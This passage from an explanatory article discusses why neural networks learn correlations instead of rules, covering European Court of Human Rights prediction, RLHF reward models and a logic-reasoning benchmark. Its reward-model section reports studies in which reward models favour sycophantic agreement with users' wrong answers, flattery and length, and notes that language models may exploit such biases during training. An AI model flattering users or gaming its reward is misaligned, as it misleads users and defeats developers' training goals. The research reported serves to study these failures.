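Steging and Zbiegien studied this problem in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose seventeen judges have the final say and sometimes overturn the Chamber. Steging and Zbiegien wanted to predict the Grand Chamber's decisions, so they treated every Chamber verdict as indeterminate.

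The researchers collected 5,902 Chamber and 191 Grand Chamber judgments on Article 6, the article whose expert model supplied the simulated fair trial cases. They trained a Longformer, a language model that can read about 4,096 word pieces at once, on judgments from before 2015 and tested it on later ones. The model used the court's description of the facts to predict whether there was a violation. Most Grand Chamber cases were too long for the model and lost part of their text.

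Because violations are much more common in the files, the researchers made seven balanced training sets for each court, with 1,376 cases in each Chamber set and 116 in each Grand Chamber set. (The Chamber sets probably also contain Grand Chamber cases, because each has 688 non-violations, which is the total for both courts.) They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber verdicts. Most were adapted from the cardiac arrest study, with the seven judges in place of the experts. The table gives the mean MCC over the seven training sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

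| Treatment of Chamber cases | Assumption | Grand Chamber test | Chamber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the verdict (the usual method) | The Grand Chamber would have agreed | -4.67 (6.10) | 14.43 (2.61) |
| Leave them out | Grand Chamber cases are typical of all cases | 18.74 (19.96) | 0.14 (2.95) |
| Leave them out and weight the Grand Chamber cases | Any case could have gone to the Grand Chamber, and the file shows everything that affected this | 23.11 (17.36) | 1.23 (6.78) |
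| Copy the most similar Grand Chamber case | The software's measure of similarity is legally meaningful | 5.49 (10.97) | 9.10 (6.60) |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | All votes are equally valid | -5.86 (14.71) | 16.17 (4.35) |
| Use the share of judges who found a violation | An average of votes is meaningful | 1.89 (17.31) | 14.47 (3.93) |
| Violation if any judge found one | That judge is right | 1.42 (19.20) | 11.58 (5.52) |
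| No violation if any judge found none | That judge is right | 3.86 (16.55) | 14.37 (3.06) |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Unanimous judges are right | 1.29 (13.40) | 15.15 (3.71) |

The usual method did no better than chance on Grand Chamber cases, while training on weighted Grand Chamber cases alone gave the best score. On Chamber cases the order was reversed. The Grand Chamber test contains only 34 cases, so these results are weak evidence that the usual method learns the wrong court's decisions. Each additional correct answer raises MCC by about 6 points, so a score of 23.11 corresponds to about 21 correct answers and -4.67 to about 16. Random guessing on a test of this size would give scores with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Averaging over seven training sets does not remove this uncertainty, because all seven networks were tested on the same 34 cases.

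The results also varied widely between training sets that were nearly the same. Each Grand Chamber set contained the same 58 non-violations and 58 of the 99 available violations, but the scores of the networks trained on them had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points. Weighting appeared to raise scores by about 4 points, which is less than the effect of a single test case on the score.

The Chamber test, with 871 cases, is more reliable. Networks trained only on Grand Chamber cases had no measurable skill at predicting Chamber verdicts, with or without weighting. The two courts may decide differently, 116 training cases may be too few, or the disputes that reach the Grand Chamber may be unusual. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

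None of the scores is high. For comparison, Steging and Zbiegien cite an earlier study with a similar split by year, which reported average MCCs between 8.16 and 26.30, depending on the test year. The networks in the new study were too inaccurate to have learned anything like the full rule for a fair trial. The clearest finding is that the treatment of the labels changed the predictions. For one Chamber case, the average prediction ranged from 0.02 when the networks were trained only on unanimous cases to 0.93 when a single judge's vote was enough to label a case a violation. Steging and Zbiegien examined this case and another with an equally wide range, and found no clear reason why the predictions differed.

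Whether the usual labels are wrong depends on the question, as with the pneumonia model. A Chamber judgment binds the state unless the Grand Chamber changes it, so a lawyer predicting how a Chamber will probably rule can use Chamber verdicts as they stand. The verdicts are unreliable when a developer treats them as final answers about whether the state violated Article 6.

### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

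Older text classifiers for this court often scored far higher, but some did so partly by using legally irrelevant cues. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on a widely used collection of about 11,000 cases. Its macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on violations and non-violations, was 81.23. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same model's score fell to 51.16, close to the maximum of about 50 expected from a coin toss.

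The paragraph numbers helped predict the label because true outcomes were missing. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible, for example because they came too late. The collection labelled these cases as non-violations, although the court had never examined whether the state had violated anyone's rights. Admissible cases have a section on procedure before the facts, so the paragraph numbers in the facts start higher than in inadmissible cases. The facts of inadmissible cases also begin with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name and nationality and the lawyer who "represented" them. A model could therefore recognise many non-violations by low paragraph numbers or by the word "represented". Adding that word to a case with a violation was enough to reverse the prediction.

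A model trained without paragraph numbers scored no lower, with a macro-F1 of 82.67, presumably because other cues took their place. The researchers therefore used simple decision trees to find predictive words and asked an expert on the court which of them were legally irrelevant. They then trained the model alongside additional networks, which were trained to recover the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the accused state from the model's internal representation. Training rewarded the model for predicting the verdict and penalised it when these networks succeeded.

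The score hardly changed, at 81.53, and the model relied only slightly more on what a lawyer would look at. For each test case, the researchers compared the paragraphs the expert had marked with an equal number of the paragraphs that most influenced the model. The overlap rose from 31.5% to 34.5%, compared with 28.2% for paragraphs chosen at random. The researchers suspect the model had partly switched to irrelevant cues they had not found.

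Another of their experiments avoids the false non-violations because it uses only admissible cases. The model was given the articles the applicant had invoked and predicted which of them the court would find violated. Its macro-F1 was 68.23. When the researchers counted as negatives only those cases in which the applicant had invoked the article and lost, the score fell to 58.95. Part of the higher score therefore came from easy negatives, where the applicant had not invoked the article. Networks in the welfare benefit experiment gained similarly from claims with several faults.

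Almost all of this research also relies on descriptions of the facts that court staff draft and finish only after the judges have decided, so the text may contain traces of the verdict. Santosh and colleagues cite work by Medvedeva and colleagues, who found that predicting outcomes from documents written before the decision is harder.

### Letting an explicit legal model decide

*Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2022) proposed a hybrid system in which a neural network only identifies the relevant findings, and the verdict is derived from an expert's explicit model of the law rather than learned from text. The conditions for a verdict are therefore as correct as the expert's model, and a lawyer can check which findings led to the result. The network can still rely on correlations, but only when it identifies the findings.

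*Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), a follow-up study, shows how difficult this step is. Twenty-seven law students read the court's reasoning in nearly 700 cases and marked which parts of the Article 6 model each judgment dealt with. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained a separate language model for each of the 57 elements, using only the description of the facts. The average MCC was 34 for the five main issues, 30 for the 18 intermediate findings and 32 for the 34 basic facts.

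The models averaged 88% accuracy on the intermediate findings, slightly less than a program that always gives the more common answer. If errors were independent, a system with this accuracy would get all 18 findings right in only about 10% of cases. Not every error would change the verdict, but a complete system would also face a harder task. The models only had to recognise whether a case raised an issue, while a system that reaches verdicts must also determine whether the state respected the right in question.

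The hybrid avoids part of the missing-outcome problem because it does not learn from verdicts, so whether a losing party could have appealed does not affect its training. It still needs labels for the findings, which the students took from the judgments. When a judgment did not discuss an issue, they left it blank. A complaint that the court never examined could therefore look the same in the training data as one that nobody made.

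## Reward models trained on inconsistent human preferences

A reward model learns from people's opinions, whereas the networks trained on court and hospital files learned from verdicts and deaths. Developers show people a prompt and two answers from a language model, ask which answer is better, and train the reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores. They then use the scores to train the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is usually itself a language model, already trained on a huge amount of text.

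The people who choose, called annotators, may have guidelines, for example to prefer accurate and harmless answers. These guidelines are the rule to be learned, but an ordinary reward model isn't given them. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that most preference datasets record which answer won but not why, and that many don't document the criteria. The developers of HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. A reward model can therefore learn the guidelines only as far as the choices reflect them, and it may instead learn features that tend to go with preferred answers, such as length.

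### What the training loss measures

For each pair, the reward model gives both answers a score *r*, and training reduces the loss

$$
-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person would choose the first answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

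Suppose annotators judge many comparable pairs, and 70% of the judgments favour answer A over answer B. If *d* is A's lead, the average loss is

$$
L(d) = -0.7 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.3 \ln \sigma(-d)
$$

Its slope is σ(*d*) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.7, which means

$$
d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85
$$

The model has learned what share of annotators preferred each answer. The gap between the two answers' scores is the same whether 70% of the annotators applied the guidelines correctly and 30% made mistakes, or 30% applied them correctly and 70% preferred the longer answer. In the second case the wrong answer gets the higher score, and, as with the pneumonia records, more data of the same kind would not help.

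Developers who collect several judgments per pair often keep only the majority's choice, which turns a 70 to 30 split into 100 to 0. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this practice with training on every individual judgment, using the MultiPref dataset. It measured the average probability that a reward model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. After training on majority labels, this was 0.79 for pairs on which the annotators agreed and 0.66 for pairs that most of them had called a tie. Training on every judgment lowered the figures to 0.67 and 0.58. But with either method, the models separated the answers about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Real reward models therefore follow the formula only loosely. Each pair has only a few labels, so a model has to estimate the balance of opinion from other pairs that look similar.

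### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates are low for data meant to define good behaviour. Of the figures below, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) collects two, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives the two for HH-RLHF, and the last two come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | people with the recorded choices | 76% agree |
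| Answers to general instructions | annotators with each other | 73% agree |
| HH-RLHF | researchers with annotators | 63% agree |
| HH-RLHF | 50 new participants with the recorded choices | 56.1% agree |
| MultiPref | four annotators per pair | 39% of pairs divided |
| HelpSteer2 | three to five annotators per pair | 24% of pairs divided |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 56.1% is close to chance. The figures for divided pairs can't be compared with the others because they count any pair on which several people disagreed, unless those people gave only ties and slight preferences.

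An agreement rate also gives little information about why annotators disagree. Annotators would agree 73% of the time if each had an 84% chance of picking the better answer in every pair, which would look like carelessness. They would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would look like a mix of clear cases and matters of taste.

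Zhang and colleagues tried to separate annotators' mistakes from real differences in preference by reading pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on and listing one or more likely reasons for each. They found errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% of these pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences in length were a likely reason in 38% and 44%, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers had 356 and 53 words. An annotator could prefer either answer without making a mistake. However, the researchers inferred the reasons from the texts and agreed only moderately with one another.

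Some labels seem to be mistakes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a 2024 report, found that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength improved the reward model's performance on the validation data. That suggests that many of these labels were wrong, although flipping would also help if they reflected unusual tastes. Wu asked 50 participants to justify each of their choices, and on four trials per person he showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time. This suggests that many participants had no firm reason for choosing one answer over the other, though it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

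### Choices that go against agreed principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared choices with written principles more directly in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They had the language model GPT-4o decide which answer better followed each of 21 short principles, such as rejecting cruelty, judging each principle separately. Among pairs where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, the human choices in HH-RLHF went against the principles in 28.9% of cases, and those of three reward models did so in between 21% and 23%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the figures were 14.4% for the human choices and between 13% and 18% for the reward models.

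If the human deviations were all random mistakes, a reward model that averaged over enough similar pairs would go against the principles much less often than the annotators did. The reward models improved on the annotators only modestly in HH-RLHF and hardly at all in the other dataset. They may have learned a shared preference that conflicts with the principles, or they may just have been inaccurate. GPT-4o may also have interpreted the principles differently from most people. Its own choices went against them less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising since it also judged what the principles required. The annotators had never received these 21 principles as instructions, so a deviation is not necessarily a failure to follow their guidelines.

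### Wrong labels that accuracy hardly reveals

The loss formula explains why reward models can look robust to wrong labels. If everyone prefers A to B and a researcher flips 30% of the labels at random, the score gap that minimises the loss shrinks to 0.85, but A still scores higher. Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Keeping 79% can mean doing little better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. For example, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to 55%.

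Wu found a similar pattern in HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. It took about 16% flipped labels to halve the average score gap for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real disagreement probably resembles the more harmful case, since people are most likely to differ on close pairs.

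As the labels got worse, the correlation between the scores and answer length rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped. Labels with half flipped contain no information about which answer is better, so the preference for length must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the pretrained network or the way training changes it.

### Same content, different style

Researchers test whether a reward model relies on length or style by holding the content fixed and varying one feature, much as Bench-Capon varied a claimant's age. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on right and wrong answers in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings. Even the best models scored little better than chance on the hard pairs, in which the wrong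 answer had the more elaborate style.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair of answers. Across all five features, the models they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

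List formatting shows how a mild preference in the labels becomes a strong one in the model. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers was structured as a list, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, minimizing the loss would make the list's score higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, and even that small difference would make the model prefer the list every time. In the tests, the models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. People also tended to prefer the lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs, so the models' preference isn't clearly a fault.

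The researchers also retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the rewritten answer is labeled as worse, a remedy similar to the tailored training sets for benefit claims. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a major benchmark. For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length and with a wordier version of the correct one. An older model performed at chance when the lengths were similar but favoured the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.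 Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The clearest failures came from sycophancy, or agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt and counted how often the model scored the suggested answer highest.

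| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. AllenAI-Llama-8B would look almost perfect on a test in which users are always right, but when the user is wrong, it still favours the user's answer more than half the time. The correct answers in these tests are not a matter of taste, so a guideline to prefer accurate answers would rule out every error in the first column.

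Fein and colleagues reduced some biases without retraining. They averaged the difference between a network's internal activations for, say, hedged and direct answers, and removed that component before the network computed its score. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 69.3% or higher, compared with 70.1% before. The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can also lead a language model to exploit another during training. If long answers no longer raise its score, the model may start to raise it through flattery or a confident tone.

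### What pretraining contributes

Reward models are arguably better placed to learn guidelines than the small legal networks were. A multilayer perceptron starts with random weights and has to learn every condition from the training cases. A pretrained language model may already represent concepts such as truth or rudeness, so it only has to learn from the labels which of them matter. *SparseRM* (2025) supports this view. It finds features inside a language model that distinguish preferred from rejected answers and trains only a small scoring layer on top of them. On a dataset about truthfulness, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct.

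This explanation also fits the modest amount of data that reward models need. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that 10,000 preference pairs were often enough on a general benchmark, and that training on 10,000 pairs from one dataset could work better than training on 140,000 from another.

But a reward model can represent a concept without basing its decision on it. In the sycophancy test, the models picked the correct answer before the user made a suggestion, so they had some way of identifying it, but afterwards they often scored the wrong answer higher. Pretraining can also supply the misleading features, since a network that represents truth will also represent length, politeness and confidence.

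### Judging against a written rule

Another approach states the rule in words, so the model doesn't have to infer it from choices. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything, a reward model that reads a principle, a prompt and several answers, then ranks the answers by how well they follow the principle. They wrote 200 principles, such as favouring concise language without jargon, and used 50 of them in a new benchmark of 1,002 rankings. They report that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles and that theirs did much better. With a well-chosen principle, RewardAnything also achieved the best results at the time on an established benchmark.

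This is evidence that stating the rule helps, but the benchmark has no independent answer key. Four language models ranked the answers, an algorithm combined their rankings, and two people checked each result. The two agreed on 89% of the rankings, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.57). A high score therefore means agreement with other language models' reading of the principle, to the extent that human checkers accepted it.

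Those readings can differ greatly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for its model Claude. They asked five language models whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%.

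He and colleagues then borrowed methods of interpretation from law, such as telling every model to read the rule narrowly. The models usually disagreed less on the five most disputed rules when given such an instruction, though some instructions helped only with particular rules. The models could still agree on a wrong reading, for example if all of them were told to read a rule too narrowly.

Specific rules work better than general ones. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against hard rules first and uses broader principles to break ties. On one benchmark, it judged pairs more accurately when the hard rules decided them. Across several benchmarks, the two answers tied on the hard rules in 41% to 42% of pairs, and the system chose the preferred answer in only 58% to 59% of those ties using the principles.

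Models given an explicit rule still react to features irrelevant to it. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the options in a scoring guide changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that scores also changed when researchers renumbered a guide's levels but kept their descriptions. Neither change affects what the guide means, so these shifts are errors under any interpretation of the guide.

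### Guidelines without a single right answer

Many guidelines do not determine the better answer in every pair. Buyl and colleagues found that their principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, for instance when one answer was more helpful and the other more cautious. In many other pairs, no principle favoured either answer. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same point about rules such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech, which don't specify how to weigh one against the other in borderline cases. In such cases, there may be no correct choice until someone decides which principle takes priority, whereas a missing medical outcome is a fact that nobody observed.

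The guidelines do not amount to a rule for such pairs, so it makes no sense to ask whether a reward model has learned it. When annotators split 70 to 30, the 30% were not necessarily wrong, and a model that agrees with the majority has not necessarily applied the guidelines correctly. Researchers can still test whether a model weighs the principles as people do. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict and compared the models' rankings with the annotators'. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF alone ordered 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators.

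A language model that learned only to maximise the reward model's score would lose the balance of opinion, even if the reward model reproduced it exactly. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the score gap is 0.85, that answer always has the higher score, so the language model would give it every time.

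## A logic task where ample data still taught correlations

Most of the training sets described so far had defects such as too few cases, wrong facts or missing outcomes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, avoided these defects by training BERT, a language model from Google, on hundreds of thousands of logic problems whose labels they computed from a known rule. BERT still did not learn the rule, so scarce or faulty data can't be the only reason networks learn correlations instead of rules.

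### Deciding whether a statement follows

In the SimpleLogic task, each problem lists some facts about a person called Alice, such as "Alice is frail", and some if-then rules, such as "If frail, then helpless". The network must predict whether another statement about Alice follows from them. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many if-then rules, each with one to three conditions. The adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer, so a problem may include the rule "If impatient, then long".

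The if-then rules differ from problem to problem, so BERT had to learn the general rule for deciding what follows from them. A simple procedure called forward chaining always gives the correct answer. It starts from the facts, applies every if-then rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

One published problem has ten adjectives, 36 if-then rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. The question is whether she is disgusted.

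| Round | If-then rules that add something | Alice is now also |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | frail → helpless; frail → broad-minded | helpless, broad-minded |
| 2 | helpless → impatient | impatient |
| 3 | impatient → long | long |
| 4 | none | – |

Three of the if-then rules end in "disgusted", but each requires Alice to be fancy, blushing or frantic, and none of these follows, so the answer is no. Zhang and colleagues grade problems by reasoning depth, from 0 to 6. The depth is the number of successive steps in the shortest proof if the answer is yes, and roughly the number of steps needed to show that every possible proof fails if the answer is no.

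### A set of weights that solves the task

To show that BERT can represent forward chaining, Zhang and colleagues worked out suitable weights by hand. The version they used has twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information between positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately.

With the constructed weights, the first layer turns each if-then rule into a record of three conditions and a conclusion. Each of these four entries has a code for its adjective and a number for whether it is true. If an if-then rule has fewer than three conditions, always-true conditions fill the remaining places. A fact becomes an if-then rule whose conditions are all always true.

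Every later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Attention matches each condition with conclusions that have the same code and copies their truth value. The copy is slightly inexact: a true value arrives as a number between 0.8 and 1, and a false one as a number between 0 and 0.2. Three true conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, while a set with any false condition adds up to at most 2.2. If *s* is the sum, the small network computes

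$$
10\,\big[\max(0,\, s-2.3) - \max(0,\, s-2.4)\big]
$$

This is 0 when *s* is 2.3 or less and 1 when *s* is 2.4 or more, so the conclusion becomes true exactly when all three conditions are true.

Twelve layers allow ten rounds, and SimpleLogic needs only six. When Zhang and colleagues ran this version of BERT, it solved every problem using only a small part of the available weights. BERT therefore had enough capacity for the task. The construction does not show that training can find such weights. The tort law networks, by contrast, did learn the full rule when their training data contained every possible case.

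### The same problems in different proportions

Drawing problems evenly from all possible ones would have been useless, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 if-then rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other sampling methods:

- Rule-priority sampling chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and if-then rules at random, fills them in at random, and computes the answer by forward chaining.
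- Label-priority sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and if-then rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and a given problem has the same answer under both. The methods differ only in how often they produce each kind of problem. The researchers used each method to draw 80,000 problems at each of the seven depths, then split each resulting dataset of 560,000 into training, validation and test sets.

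They trained three BERT models, one on each dataset and one on a mixture of the two. They also tested the mixture-trained model on data from a slightly altered version of label-priority sampling, in which statements tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each depth.

| Training | Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
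| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

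Each network did well on problems sampled the same way as its training data. At depth 6, changing the sampling method cut the rule-priority network's accuracy from 95.5% to 57.3% and the label-priority network's from 99.0% to 69.2%. Training on both kinds of data did not fix this. Accuracy was 95.6% on the mixture but fell to 55.2% on the altered sampling.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers*, and the correct answer was no for about 76% of their rule-priority problems at depth 6. If the original test had a similar mix, a program that always answers no would have beaten the label-priority network, which scored 69.2% at that depth. The share of no answers is only about 35% at depth 2 and rises steadily with depth. This probably explains why the network seemed to improve on harder problems, from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6.

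When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, the networks again did poorly on problems from the other sampling method, but the failure started at a different depth. At depth 6, the rule-priority network scored 50.0% on the other method's problems and the label-priority network scored 69.9%. At depth 1, however, the label-priority network scored 92.5% on rule-priority problems, compared with 66.9% in the original experiment. Enström and colleagues used the same training settings and random seeds, and they attribute such differences to hardware and software.

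### Why longer problems tend to have the answer yes

Adding the rule "If long, then fancy" to the problem about frail Alice makes her fancy. Under an existing rule, anyone frail, long and fancy is disgusted, so the answer changes to yes. An extra if-then rule can never change a yes to a no, because every earlier proof still works, a property logicians call monotonicity.

As a result, the number of if-then rules predicts the answer. Among the rule-priority problems, the answer is yes for 49.9% of those with 38 if-then rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also make a yes more likely, while more conditions per rule make it less likely. These correlations come from logic itself, whereas the ink marks on pictures of skin lesions depended on how doctors had prepared the pictures. The logical correlations will appear in almost any collection of such problems unless someone designs the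 collection to avoid them. Their exact pattern depends on the sampling method, so a network that relies on them makes mistakes when the method changes.

To test whether BERT used the number of if-then rules to predict answers, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data. They discarded problems until half of the answers were yes for every rule count up to 80, which covers 90% of the original data. They kept the dataset's size and its distribution of rule counts the same, so they had to generate 5.6 million problems to end up with 560,000. The table shows accuracy at depth 6.

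| Training | Rule-priority test | Balanced test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The first network's accuracy fell 7.2 points on the balanced test, from 95.5% to 88.3%, while the network trained on balanced data lost 2.6 points. The first network probably lost more because it used the number of if-then rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that its drop can have no other cause, which is slightly too strong, because the balanced test's problems may simply be harder. Training on balanced data also improved accuracy on label-priority problems by about 11 points, but accuracy stayed far below the 99.0% reached by the network trained on such problems.

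### Whether every such correlation can be removed

Balancing one feature was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues argue that balancing many at once is infeasible. Suppose the answer is yes for a share *p* of the problems with some feature, where *p* is more than half. Balancing them means keeping all the problems with the answer no and an equal number with the answer yes, which is a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of the total. To keep the dataset the same size, the researchers have to generate *k* times as many problems, where

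$$
k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}
$$

Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes, so *k* is about 5.5. Among those whose if-then rules also have an average length in a certain narrow range, the share is 97.5% and *k* is 20. If the problems also have exactly 58 if-then rules, the share is 99.1% and *k* is about 56. Combined features predict the answer better, so *k* rises steeply with each feature added. Some features may also be too complicated for anyone to think of.

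This argument applies to discarding surplus problems from a random sample. Someone who knows the general rule could instead construct problems in pairs, which Zhang and colleagues did not try. The problem about frail Alice contains "If blushing, then gifted" twice. Replacing one copy with "If long, then fancy" changes the answer from no to yes but leaves the number of facts, if-then rules and conditions the same. A training set of such pairs would balance all three features without discarding anything. It would resemble the tailored benefit claims, which also differed from valid claims only in details that affected the answer. Editing the problems this way could introduce new correlations, so the network would still need tests on problems from other sources.

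### What failure on another sampling proves

All the labels here are correct, so the rule-priority network's 4.5% error rate on rule-priority problems at depth 6 is enough to show that it had not learned the rule exactly. Testing it on problems from the second sampling method shows how wrong it can be.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT learned statistical features instead of the correct reasoning, but their results do not rule out that it learned something like the rule. The network trained on rule-priority problems got 99.3% of label-priority problems right at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3. Counting facts and if-then rules is unlikely to produce such scores, given how poorly the same network did at depth 6. It may have learned to chain a few steps correctly and relied on correlations for longer proofs. The label-priority network shows much less sign of this, since it was close to chance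 on rule-priority problems at depth 2.

The difference affects what to do next. A network that chains three steps correctly might need more layers or more training examples of deep problems, while one that only counts if-then rules needs different training data. Accuracy alone can't reliably distinguish the two, and Zhang and colleagues did not examine how their trained networks reached their answers.

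### Learning one proof step at a time

Enström and colleagues tested whether networks avoid the correlations if they also learn from proofs. They used BART, a pretrained language model of similar size to BERT that can write text. One version learned to write a whole proof followed by the answer. The other learned to name only one if-then rule that applied to the current facts. An ordinary program applied that rule, added the conclusion to the facts and gave the updated problem back to the network. The table compares accuracy at depth 6 when the sampling method changed between training and testing.

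| System | Label-priority to rule-priority | Rule-priority to label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 69.9 | 50.0 |
| BART, whole proofs | 76.5 | 63.4 |
| BART, single steps with a program | 99.49 | 100 |

Learning whole proofs did not solve the problem. The version that scored 76.5% had learned that the answer to deep problems is usually no, and it recognised only 3% of the statements that did follow. Averaged over all depths, the other whole-proof network in the table scored 75.2%, below BERT's 84.7%.

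BART performed single steps almost perfectly for every combination of training and test data. Enström and colleagues conclude that working step by step helps networks avoid the misleading correlations. But splitting the proofs into steps also turned 840,000 problems into almost four million training examples, which they acknowledge may have helped. The program also took over the hardest part of the task. The network never needed more than one step of reasoning to find an if-then rule whose conditions were already among the facts, and the program kept track of what followed. The result is good evidence that BART can learn a single step, but not that it can learn the whole procedure.

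Even the single steps were affected by correlations, this time from pretraining. BART occasionally replaced a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless", or concluded that Alice was cute after proving that she was adorable. These substitutions make sense in ordinary English but are mistakes in this task, where the words are unrelated. Such errors were rare, and more than 99% of the proofs were completely correct.

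### Training data that make shortcuts useless

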